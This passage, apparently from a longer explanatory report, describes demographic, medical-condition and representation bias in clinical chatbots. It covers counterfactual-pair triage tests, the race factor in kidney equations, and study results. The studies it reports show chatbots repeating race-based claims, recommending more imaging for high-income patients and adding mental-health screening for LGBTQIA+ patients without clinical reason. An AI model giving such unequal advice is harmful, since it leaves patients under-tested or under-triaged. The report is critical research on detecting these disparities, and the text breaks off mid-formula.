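# Demographic, medical-condition and representation bias in healthcare language models

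## Clinical chatbots and the three kinds of bias

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then tuned to answer questions. A clinical chatbot is an LLM that gives health information, triage or treatment advice to patients or clinicians. Its bias can take three forms. Demographic bias is an unjustified difference in output that depends on a patient's race, sex, age, income or similar attribute. Medical-condition bias is an unjustified difference in the advice or caution given for different illnesses. Representation bias is incomplete or wrong output that occurs because the training text underrepresents or distorts some groups or illnesses. Doctors' decisions have long differed between groups of patients without good reason, and LLMs learn partly from what those doctors wrote.

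### Who uses clinical chatbots

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% had used a chatbot for at least one of eight medical reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing their symptoms. Some 15% had used one to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the use in which a biased answer can do harm fastest.

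Chatbot use varies by race and income. The share using them was 29% among white adults, 35% among Black adults, 39% among Hispanic adults and 56% among Asian adults, though the last figure covers only English speakers. It was 48% in upper-income families and 28% in lower-income ones. Even so, some people use chatbots because they cannot afford other care. In a late-2025 West Health-Gallup survey, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 14% of recent users said they were unable to pay for a doctor's visit. Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues argue in *Solidarity or Segregation?* (2026) that errors do the most harm to such users, who have no regular clinician to catch them.

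ChatGPT is the best-known consumer tool. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask it health questions each week, up from 230 million in January according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Since July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity have announced similar products. A connected record may reveal a patient's age, sex or past diagnoses even if the patient never typed them, which gives the model more information that could bias its answers. OpenAI has physicians write test scenarios and grading rubrics, and the qualities it names are accuracy, safety, communication, context awareness, completeness and appropriate escalation, but not equal treatment of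 different patients.

Clinicians have adopted the technology just as quickly. Spichak, a correspondent for the Journal of Medical Internet Research, puts the share of physicians who use AI tools at work above 80%. Many use OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, its monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 between January 2024 and June 2026, and American clinicians sent it 270 million queries over that period. Only 13.9% of the queries concerned diagnosis. The blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026), written for Swiss doctors, reports that 33.1% concerned treatment and that between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field, where a biased answer is harder for the doctor to notice. The post also notes that three of the study's authors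 work for OpenEvidence and that the study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

Some hospitals prefer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* explains that these models appeal to hospitals because patient data can stay inside the institution. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes a European university hospital that built the open-weight model Qwen3-235B into its record system. Over five months, 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it, mainly to find information and prepare documents.

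Chinese hospitals have gone further in using language models for clinical decisions. In *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. They found that 48 of the hospitals had announced a total of 58 deployments of DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, by June 2025. The hospitals meant 35 of these to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments. None of the announcements reported a fairness check, while 6 of the 27 published studies in the same review did. Because the announcements were publicity, hospitals may have run checks without mentioning them.

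These hospitals do not all run the same version of DeepSeek. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* that in early 2025, five of the six top-ranked hospitals that gave a precise version ran the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. Most of ten other hospitals ran reduced versions with 32 or 70 billion. A hospital running a reduced version cannot assume that the results of a bias test on the full version apply to its own.

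### How the models learn

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it processes a huge body of text, the pretraining corpus, and at each point gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Put formally, the procedure minimises

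L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding tokens),

where the sum runs over all the positions in the corpus.

This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If nine in ten passages about a rash call it red and the rest call it purple or brown, a model that fits those passages well will produce "red" about nine times in ten, whatever colour the rash is on most patients. A disease that appears in only a few documents adds few terms to the sum, so a model can be wrong about it with little increase in its total loss.

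Pretraining alone yields a program that continues text, and a plausible continuation of a patient's question may be another patient's question. Developers therefore add a second stage, tuning on human feedback. In a common version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r, such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

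1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being preferred, and a wider gap raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the LLM towards high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained version. Many developers now use AI systems for part of the rating.

Feedback strongly influences a chatbot's tone and caution, such as whether it answers a question about a dose or sends the user to a doctor. If raters reward extra warnings on psychiatric questions and plain answers on heart questions, the chatbot will tend to learn to give them. Tuning also trains models to reject openly prejudiced statements, but it may not remove the associations that pretraining left in the parameters. A chatbot can therefore reject a stereotype when a user asks about it directly and still give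 advice that fits the stereotype.

### The three-part definition

The three kinds of bias come from *Foundation Metrics for Evaluating Effectiveness of Healthcare Conversations Powered by Generative AI* (Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a way to grade healthcare chatbots from the user's point of view. The paper describes bias in general as discriminatory treatment in a chatbot's responses.

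Demographic bias, as they define it, covers disparities or favouritism based on attributes such as race, gender, age or socioeconomic status. In a hypothetical case, two people describe the same week of back pain to a chatbot. One mentions her law firm and the other her cleaning shifts, and the chatbot suggests physiotherapy only to the lawyer.

Medical-condition bias arises when a model gives inconsistent or unequal recommendations for different conditions without a clinical reason. Abbasian and colleagues give overly conservative advice as an example. A chatbot would show this bias if it gave clear instructions to a user who forgot a thyroid tablet but only warned a user who forgot an antidepressant to consult a doctor, even though missing one dose of the antidepressant was no more dangerous and its leaflet was just as clear.

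Representation bias occurs when the training data underrepresent or overlook certain groups or conditions, so the model gives incomplete or inaccurate information. A user with dark skin might ask what the early rash of Lyme disease looks like and get a description of a bright red ring, because most descriptions in the training data were of light skin. Training data can also cover a group or condition extensively but inaccurately, as when old records reflect unequal treatment. The result for the patient is much the same, so it makes sense to count distorted text as representation bias too.

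Demographic bias and medical-condition bias appear in a model's output, so a tester can find them without knowing how the model was built. Representation bias is in the training text, and it can cause either of the others. In the Lyme example, suppose the chatbot goes on to tell a light-skinned user to see a doctor this week, but tells a dark-skinned user with the same infection that the mark is probably a bruise. This is demographic bias caused by representation bias. Scarce text on a rare disease could likewise cause medical-condition bias, with the chatbot offering only "ask a specialist" when it would have given full advice on a common disease of equal risk.

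Bias can also have causes other than poor representation. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications* and distinguished the sources of bias from its harms. The sources are the data, the model's design and training, and the way people deploy it. The harms include unfair allocation of care, reinforcement of stereotypes, and differences in output quality. The researchers illustrate bias from the model itself with a study in which Google's Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to recommend strong opioids on identical inputs. That is a clear difference between the products, but it does not by itself show that either treated any group of patients worse.

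Suenghataiphorn and colleagues call bias in clinical LLMs pervasive, but their evidence is too weak to support that claim. They combined the studies in a narrative and did not calculate an overall effect size. They also saw a risk that researchers report mainly positive results, and they cite four studies that found no significant bias. None of the 38 studies they reviewed examined deployment. Their search ended in January 2025, before most of the models now in use existed.

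Abbasian and colleagues also distinguish bias from fairness. They define fairness as equal treatment and consistent quality for users from all demographic groups, and bias as unjustified preferences, disparities or discrimination. In their example, a model is trained on data that come mostly from white men and include few Hispanic women. This imbalance biases the model, which then responds unfairly to Hispanic women. Fairness in this sense cannot require identical answers, since a pregnant user and a 70-year-old man may rightly get different advice about the same drug. Identifying bias therefore depends on which differences count as "unjustified", a term Abbasian and colleagues leave largely undefined.

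Abbasian and colleagues suggest measuring bias with an agreement index, the share of stereotyped statements that a chatbot agrees with. Their sample statement is that people of a selected ethnic group are usually addicted to drugs. A chatbot that agreed with 6 statements out of 200 would score 0.03. The index is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but it measures only what a chatbot will endorse. Feedback tuning trains chatbots to do well on exactly that, and one with a low score may still give skewed advice. The index also leaves most of their definition of bias untested. The benchmarks they list for bias are general tests of stereotypes, toxicity and truthfulness, and none compares a chatbot's advice for different illnesses.

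### Counterfactual pairs and triage

A more direct method is to ask a chatbot for advice and check whether the advice changes with the patient. The tester writes a short patient case, called a vignette, and a second version that differs only in the attribute being tested. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Many of these tests concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, such as advising a patient with a heart attack to book an appointment. Over-triage means treating a case as more urgent than it is, such as sending someone with a common cold to the emergency department. Under-triage can be fatal, and Barnhart and colleagues cite a test in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged just over half of true emergencies. Over-triage leads to unnecessary bills, tests and worry, and it fills emergency rooms.

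In a complete pair, version A might read: "A 58-year-old man has had a tight feeling in his chest for 40 minutes. It spreads to his left arm and he is sweating. He takes tablets for high blood pressure. Should he seek care immediately, today, this week, or manage at home?" Version B replaces "man", "his" and "he" with "woman", "her" and "she" and is otherwise identical. Physicians agree beforehand that the correct answer to both is "immediately".

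Suppose the chatbot answers "immediately" for the man and "today" for the woman. The answer has flipped, and the woman's version is an under-triage. The patient's sex is the obvious explanation because nothing else in the prompt differs, but the flip could also be due to chance. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. A tester therefore needs many pairs and repeated runs. If the answer changes in 14 pairs out of 200, the flip rate is 7%, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often answers change when the prompt stays the same.

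Comparing the chatbot's answers with the physicians' answer matters as much as comparing them with each other. If the chatbot had said "today" to both patients, the pair would have shown no difference between the sexes, but both answers would have been dangerously wrong. A flip rate also doesn't show which sex is disadvantaged. Seven flips against women and seven against men give the same 7% as fourteen against women, so the tester has to record which version got the less urgent answer.

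Counterfactual pairs suit demographic bias best. Testing for medical-condition bias would require swapping the illness, which usually changes the correct advice, so someone must first establish that the two conditions call for equal caution. Pairs can also fail to reveal representation bias. If the corpus contains almost nothing about a rare disease, the chatbot may give a man and a woman the same poor answer, and only a comparison with a specialist's answer will show that it is poor.

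## When a difference in medical advice is justified

When a chatbot advises two patients differently, a tester has to decide whether the difference is justified. The usual starting rule is that patients with the same clinical facts should get the same advice, whoever they are. That rule works for many complaints, from a sprained ankle to crushing chest pain, but it fails when a patient's sex, age or circumstances affect which care is best.

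### The counterfactual standard

Computer scientists have stated the rule formally. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. As a formula,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every alternative value a′. Here A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex, X is whatever else one observes about the person, U is the set of unobserved background factors, which the attribute does not cause, and Ŷ is the prediction. The arrow means setting the attribute to a value and letting any consequences follow. One of their examples is a car insurer. Drivers of one race are more likely to own red cars but no more likely to crash. An insurer that charges more for red cars treats them unfairly even if it never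 records race, because the same drivers might have owned cars of another colour had their race been different.

Counterfactual pairs of vignettes apply a simpler rule. A tester who changes "man" to "woman" leaves every other word alone, including any fact that would probably have been different in a woman. Kusner and colleagues warn that comparing two people who match on their other facts is a different test from asking what would have happened to one person in another group. The version that fits text comes from Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. If x is a text, x′ the same text with the identity word swapped, and f the program's score, the program passes when

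|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text and every swap, where ε is a small tolerance. They were studying programs that detect abusive comments, one of which gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. For a chatbot, f could be the probability that it tells the patient to seek care immediately.

A finding of bias from such a pair rests on four premises:

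1. The two vignettes state the same clinical facts and differ only in the patient's identity.
2. Identity is clinically irrelevant: for a clinician who knows those facts, it has no bearing on which advice is best.
3. The chatbot advises the two patients differently, and by more than chance would produce.
4. A difference in advice is unjustified when the best advice is the same for both patients.

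If all four premises hold, the chatbot shows demographic bias. Premise 1 can fail when a swap changes more than the tester intended, for example when a first name suggests a patient's class or birthplace as well as race. Checking premise 3 takes careful measurement, and premise 4 is hard to dispute.

Premise 2 is the most open to challenge. Garg and colleagues met the same difficulty in detecting abusive comments. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight", so a good program should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and suggest leaving them out of the test. In medicine, a clinician has to decide which pairs are asymmetric before anyone sees the chatbot's answers.

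### Attributes that change the right advice

Sex is the clearest case of a justified difference. Suppose a 27-year-old has sudden pain low on one side of the abdomen. In a woman this could be an ectopic pregnancy, which can cause fatal internal bleeding, so a good chatbot will ask about her last period and recommend a pregnancy test. The possibility of pregnancy justifies this advice, and the word "woman" is only a proxy for it. A transgender man who still has a womb needs the test too. If the vignette says the patient has had her womb removed, this reason for different advice almost disappears.

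Age is harder to replace with another fact, because the risk of most cancers rises with age even among people with the same habits and family history. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) describes two American risk calculators that use age. One estimates breast cancer risk, and preventive drugs are an option at 1.67% or higher. The other estimates lung cancer risk, and a CT scan is an option at 2% or higher. Two smokers with identical histories can fall on opposite sides of the 2% threshold because one is 48 and the other is 68.

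Ancestry affects a person's likelihood of having sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. The gene is most common in people whose ancestors lived where malaria was widespread, including much of Africa and parts of the Mediterranean, the Middle East and India. A chatbot may therefore be right to raise the disease sooner for a child with painful, swollen hands whose parents come from Nigeria than for one whose parents come from Norway. Race is a poor substitute for ancestry, since a chatbot that associated the disease only with Black patients would miss a Greek or Indian child who had it. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (2023), Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware cite sickle cell anaemia as a disease that medicine has wrongly conflated with race. Once a blood test has settled the diagnosis, ancestry gives no reason to treat two patients' pain differently.

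A patient's income does not change what a drug does in the body, but it can limit which drugs she can buy. If she says she is short of money, a chatbot can reasonably mention a cheaper generic. It would be biased if it left out a better but more expensive drug, because she might qualify for help with the cost or decide to pay. Similarly, a hospital discharge plan that requires a refrigerator for insulin, a clean place to change dressings and a telephone for follow-up calls will probably fail for a man who sleeps outdoors. He may need a simpler drug schedule or a bed in a recovery shelter. If he has chest pain, his homelessness does not justify a less thorough investigation.

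These cases suggest a narrower rule. Advice may differ only as far as the attribute changes the chance of disease, the effect of a treatment or the patient's ability to follow the plan, given everything else in the vignette. (Comparing two illnesses needs a separate standard, because swapping the illness changes the clinical facts themselves.)

### Base rates

A person's chance of having a disease depends partly on the base rate, which is how common the disease is in that person's group. A test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is positive in 90% of people who have the disease and negative in 95% of people who do not.

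In a group of 10,000 people with a base rate of 1%, 100 have the disease and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 (5%) also test positive. So about 15% of the people who test positive (90 of 585) have the disease. With a base rate of 5%, the same test gives 450 true positives and 475 false positives, so a person who tests positive has about a 49% chance of having the disease.

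The same calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio of a finding is how many times more often it occurs in sick people than in healthy ones, here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Then

odds after the finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 18 gives odds of 18 to 99, or a probability of 15%. A base rate of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying by 18 gives odds of 90 to 95, or 49%.

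Whether risks of 15% and 49% call for different advice depends on the treatment. Coots and colleagues set the benefit of treating a sick person at 1 and the burden of treating anyone at c. Treating a patient whose risk is r brings an expected gain of r − c, so treatment is worthwhile only if r is greater than c. If c is 0.3, a doctor should treat the patient at 49% and order another test for the patient at 15%. If c is 0.1, the doctor should treat both, despite the difference in risk.

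Strong evidence also removes the reason to advise two groups differently. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, such as a clear biopsy result, raises the chance of disease to about 91% in a group with a 1% base rate and about 98% in a group with a 5% base rate. Almost any treatment worth giving at 98% is worth giving at 91%, so the advice should be the same. A chatbot that still advises patients from the two groups differently is giving too much weight to group membership.

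A model can also misuse a base rate by counting the same fact twice. Suppose a disease is more common in one group only because more of its members smoke. If the vignette describes both patients as smoking a pack a day, their group adds no information about their risk, and it is a mistake to rate one patient's risk higher because of it. A real difference in base rates also does not justify exaggeration, as when a model asked to invent typical patients gives nearly all of them the same race.

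Coots and colleagues measured how much racial differences in base rates matter in practice. They took risk calculators for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that include race, averaged race out of them, and compared the recommendations. The versions without race often gave inaccurate risk estimates for racial groups. For example, they underestimated heart disease and lung cancer risk for Black patients and overestimated breast and lung cancer risk for Asian patients. Yet the recommendation stayed the same for 98% of people for heart disease, 97% for breast cancer and 95% for lung cancer. Most patients whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treatment brings little gain or loss.

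The results depend on the calculators with race being accurate. The effect was larger when treatment was scarce and only the patients at highest risk could get it. But if a chatbot changed its ordinary advice by race in a fifth of cases, differences in disease risk would be an unlikely explanation given these figures, unless the tester had deliberately written cases close to the threshold.

### Race-based medicine and the kidney equation

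Race-based medicine is the use of race as if it were a biological measurement in diagnosis or treatment. The best-known example is an equation for kidney function. Measuring how fast the kidneys filter blood requires an infusion and carefully timed samples, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys filter poorly. In one widely used version from 2006, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) was

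eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black).

Suppose a man who is not Black has an eGFR of 18. He qualifies for the kidney transplant waiting list in the United States, which requires an eGFR of 20 or below. A Black man of the same age with the same creatinine has an eGFR of 18 × 1.212, or about 21.8, and does not qualify. The two men are a counterfactual pair, and the equation gives them different results by design. A successor equation published in 2009 reduced the race factor to 1.159.

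The race factor in the 2009 equation came from studies in which Black participants had measured filtration 15.9% higher on average than other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. The developers of the original 1999 equation attributed the gap to greater muscle mass. Mohottige and colleagues reply that the studies cited for this used convenience samples and measured muscle poorly, and that staff in the 1999 study had assigned patients' ethnicity by skin colour. The average from these particular American samples evidently did not hold for Black people in general, since the equations also performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and the race factor led to large overestimates in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe.

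The race factor also made Black Americans' kidneys look healthier, although they suffer kidney failure two to four times as often as white Americans. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, studied 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Without the factor, these patients would have reached the transplant threshold 1.9 years sooner. In 2021 a task force of the two main American kidney organisations recommended a new equation without race.

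The new equation omits the race factor and has different values for creatinine, age and sex. *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome* explains that deleting the factor without adjusting the rest of the old equation underestimates kidney function in Black adults. The task force also urged wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that can be used to estimate filtration without considering race. That test is more expensive and less widely available, but it measures something about the patient's own body, for which the race factor was meant as a proxy.

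American transplant centres then had to credit Black patients with the waiting time they had lost because of the old equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 109 of 274 eligible patients at one Chicago centre gained an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 received no credit because the centre could not find the old laboratory results it needed.

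*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) criticises race adjustments in calculators across medicine, not only those for kidney function, and finds that they are often made without an explanation. One calculator, which estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean, gave Black and Hispanic women lower odds. Marital status and type of insurance also predicted success in the study behind it, but the developers left those out and kept race. Vyas and colleagues argue that while the cause of a racial difference remains uncertain, doctors should prefer the practice that may reduce inequality over the one that may increase it.

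Defenders of race adjustments argue that discarding useful information hurts patients. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* presents a model in which patients of every race do better when doctors consider race along with other facts, and in which race is no different from any other predictor. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* raises a related concern that leaving race out may make predictions worst for minority patients. In the kidney debate, supporters of the old factor warned that lower estimates could lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy and to keep them off the diabetes drug metformin.

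*What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that medical societies have removed race from calculators for kidney function, lung function, heart disease risk and birth after caesarean. Two societies refused to remove it from calculators for chest surgery and for fractures from osteoporosis, because the loss of accuracy would have fallen unfairly on underserved groups. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race as a predictor in medical calculators, while only 47% were comfortable with postal code, a common substitute.

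Removing race can also leave assumptions in place that are harder to see. Black Americans have lower average lung volumes than white Americans of the same age, sex and height, and researchers disagree about how much of the gap reflects pollution, poverty and other harmful exposures. The older lung equations treated the whole gap as normal. The new one uses a single average for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that this is equivalent to assuming that exposures cause 62% of the gap, whereas an earlier study of theirs estimated about 26%. Still, several studies have found that a given lung volume predicts the same risk of death in Black and white patients, which is a good reason to leave race out when treating them. In job screening, however, a single standard can disqualify more Black applicants from work such as firefighting.

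Better predictions for a group do not always lead to better care. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined a calculator that helps doctors decide which feverish young children need a urine test for infection. Its developers had replaced race with two clinical facts, the length of the fever and any earlier infection. The new version detected infections more equally in Black and other children, but the expected value of the resulting care barely changed. The sample was small, and the study measured that value by what insurers and families would pay, which is a rough guide to a child's health.

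Using a race factor to estimate kidney function is now a clear error by American standards, while using a fracture risk calculator that asks for race is still consistent with the relevant professional society's guidance. A tester therefore has to judge each chatbot answer against the guidance in force when it was given.

### Race-based answers from chatbots in 2023

Between May and August 2023, Omiye, Lester and colleagues ran the first prominent test of chatbots for race-based medicine, published as *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023). They put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, asking each question five times, for 45 answers per chatbot. Four physicians wrote the questions from discredited formulas and from false beliefs that an earlier study had found among medical trainees. Two physicians checked every answer for debunked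 claims about race.

All four chatbots gave some race-based answers. When asked how to calculate eGFR, both OpenAI models sometimes used the race factor and justified it with the claim about muscle mass, even when the question did not mention race. In answers about lung capacity, the chatbots mentioned race only when the question did. All four described a difference in skin thickness between Black and white people that does not exist, but all correctly answered that white people do not have larger brains than Black people. GPT-4 denied in every run that Black and white patients have different pain thresholds, while Claude sometimes claimed there was a biological difference.

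These results show that the chatbots could repeat false beliefs, but not how often they did so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to expose the problem. Some of the lung answers should also be judged less harshly than the skin answers. GPT-4's statement that normal values for Black people tend to be 10–15% lower repeated an assumption long built into the standard equations. The American Thoracic Society did not publish its recommendation against race-specific equations until April 2023, too late to have much influence on models already trained.

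Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, objected that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function, as Burke and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Bombshell Stanford study finds ChatGPT and Google's Bard answer medical questions*. That objection is weaker now that so many clinicians consult AI tools. A more serious limitation is that Omiye and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot's false beliefs affected its treatment of patients. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) later examined that link by comparing language models with a human baseline on both false beliefs about race and ratings of patients' pain. The companies have since replaced all four products that Omiye and colleagues tested, so their results may not describe the current ones.

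### Ignoring an attribute that matters

A chatbot can also go wrong by giving everyone the same answer. *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Health Questions* (Levy, Sanchez Karver and colleagues, 2024) collected 187 questions about sexual and reproductive health from two American advice websites. The right answer to each depended on one or more of the user's age, sex and state. "Which is the best birth control method for me?" is an example, since the options differ by sex and age.

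The researchers put each question to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, without saying who was asking. They then repeated the question with details about the user, such as "female" or an age of 50, and measured which answers were closest in wording to the original. Both models' original answers were closest to those for women, for people aged roughly 18 to 30, and for residents of Massachusetts.

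Human reviewers also judged which groups each original answer served correctly, because similar wording does not prove that an answer is right. GPT-3.5's answers to questions that depended on sex were correct for women 98% of the time and for men 84% of the time. Its answers to questions that depended on age were correct for 25-year-olds 97% of the time and for 70-year-olds 67% of the time. The reviewers often disagreed about age, so the exact figures for age are uncertain, but the gap is large. When asked whether a person can get an IUD, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, without a parent's permission, the models tended to answer that minors in the United States can, but the law varies by state.

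The models had no information about who was asking, but they answered as though the user were a young woman and didn't mention that the advice might differ for others. This assumption will often be correct, since most people who ask about birth control are probably young women, but a 52-year-old asking about a missed period may need to hear about menopause as well as pregnancy. Counterfactual pairs would also miss this error, because the answer never changes. The chatbot could ask about age, sex or location when the answer depends on them. Levy and colleagues prefer answers that cover the different cases, so that people with sensitive questions do not have to reveal who they are.

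## Demographic bias: different advice for the same symptoms

Most research on demographic bias looks for advice that changes even though the patient's symptoms stay the same. Researchers have tested this mainly in emergency triage, where a single answer can decide who waits. They have consistently found that a word such as "homeless" or "female" can change a model's answer, but their findings often differ on which patients this disadvantages.

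### Nine models, 1,000 cases and 32 patient profiles

In the best-known test, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models the same emergency cases with different descriptions of the patient. Their preprint covered 500 cases. The full study, which Nature Medicine published in April 2025, had 1,000 cases with 32 patient profiles each and produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

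The preprint describes the method. Each case listed the patient's age, complaint, history, examination findings and vital signs. A control version gave no other personal details, and 23 further versions each added one label, such as "Black", "unhoused", "high-income" or "bisexual". The models then answered four multiple-choice questions:

1. Is the case urgent?
2. Which further tests does the patient need, from none up to advanced imaging such as a CT scan or MRI?
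3. Where should treatment take place, from an outpatient clinic up to intensive care?
4. Does the patient need a mental-health assessment?

To compare the models, Omar and colleagues converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated a bias score for each question:

bias score = average over all groups of |mean answer for the group − mean answer for the control|.

A score of 2% on the first question means that a label changed the share of "urgent" answers by an average of two percentage points, up or down. By this measure, the models' answers differed little from their own controls on three of the four questions, with scores of 0.7% to 2.3% for urgency, 0.3% to 1.2% for tests and 1.0% to 2.4% for treatment. Scores for mental-health assessment ranged from 2.2% for the smaller of two Gemma models from Google to 25.0% for the larger of two Qwen models from Alibaba. GPT-4o scored 22.2%.

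An average over 23 groups can hide a large effect on one of them. Homelessness affected the widest range of recommendations. With all nine models combined, homeless patients were slightly more likely than the control to be rated "urgent", more likely to get a hospital bed and about 41% more likely to get a mental-health assessment. Income mainly affected tests. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients and no further tests more often for low-income ones, and Mount Sinai reports the same pattern in the full study. In the most affected model, the testing score for high-income patients was 7.4% above the control.

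Race had smaller effects. The models rated Black and Native American patients urgent 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control, and recommended admitting Black, Arab and Middle Eastern patients somewhat more often. When Omar and colleagues analysed the nine models separately, only two showed any significant difference in urgency.

Labels for sexual and gender identity mainly affected answers to the fourth question. The models recommended a mental-health assessment about 32% more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual patients or the control. For the full study, Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* gives a figure of six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* repeats that figure as a comparison with other groups of patients rather than with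 medical need. That would be a far wider gap between groups than the 32% in the preprint.

Two physicians reviewed the cases in which at least five models had added a mental-health assessment after the label changed, and found no clinical reason for the assessment. One patient was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. In four of the preprint's five example cases, the label "heterosexual" also triggered the assessment. The models therefore seem to have reacted partly to any mention of a patient's sexuality, which would not normally appear in a note about back pain.

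### Which of these differences a clinician could defend

Admitting more homeless patients is the easiest difference to defend. A man with pneumonia who is just well enough to recover at home may need a hospital bed if he is homeless. That is a reason to keep him overnight for observation or admit him to a ward, but not to send him to intensive care, and it gives little reason to rate the same symptoms as more urgent when he arrives.

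The income gap in imaging has no such justification, because a CT scan is as useful for a poor patient with a head injury as for a rich one. The gap was small in most of the models, but it could still do harm, since a patient who gets no further tests may go home with an undiagnosed illness.

Omar and colleagues accept that higher rates of depression among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people may explain some of the difference in mental-health recommendations. An assessment also places little burden on the patient, so it could be worthwhile even when the risk of depression is modest. But a clinician who reasoned this way would assess many of the unlabelled patients too. The argument also doesn't fit the 70-year-old in another of the preprint's examples, who had severe chest pain spreading to the back. Such pain can be a sign of a tear in the body's main artery, which a doctor who is thinking about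 the patient's mood may miss.

The models also recommended admission more often for transgender patients. Oestrogen raises the risk of blood clots, which gives a clinician a reason to ask a transgender woman who is short of breath whether she takes it, but the models recommended admission without knowing the answer. It is hard to think of a comparable reason for rating a Black patient as more urgent than a patient with identical vital signs and no demographic label.

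Newer and more specialised systems have repeated part of this pattern. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) put the four questions to GPT-5 with 500 cases and 32 labels. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, whatever the patient's symptoms. GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same questions to OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, with 100 cases and 20 labels. OpenEvidence's answers were consistent across labels on triage, tests and treatment but differed sharply on mental-health screening. Medicine has largely codified the first three decisions, which leaves less room for a label to change the answer.

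### Swapping the patient's sex

Omar and colleagues asked only whether a case was urgent, so their test could miss smaller changes. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (immediate life-saving treatment) to level 5 (non-urgent). *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on this scale. It used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 counterfactual pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and first name, with race, age, complaint, vital signs and medication unchanged.

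The flip rate was between 9.9% and 43.8%. Young and Matthews also calculated the ratio of flips against the woman to flips against the man. If F is the flip rate and r is that ratio, the rate of flips against women exceeds the rate against men by F × (r − 1) / (r + 1).

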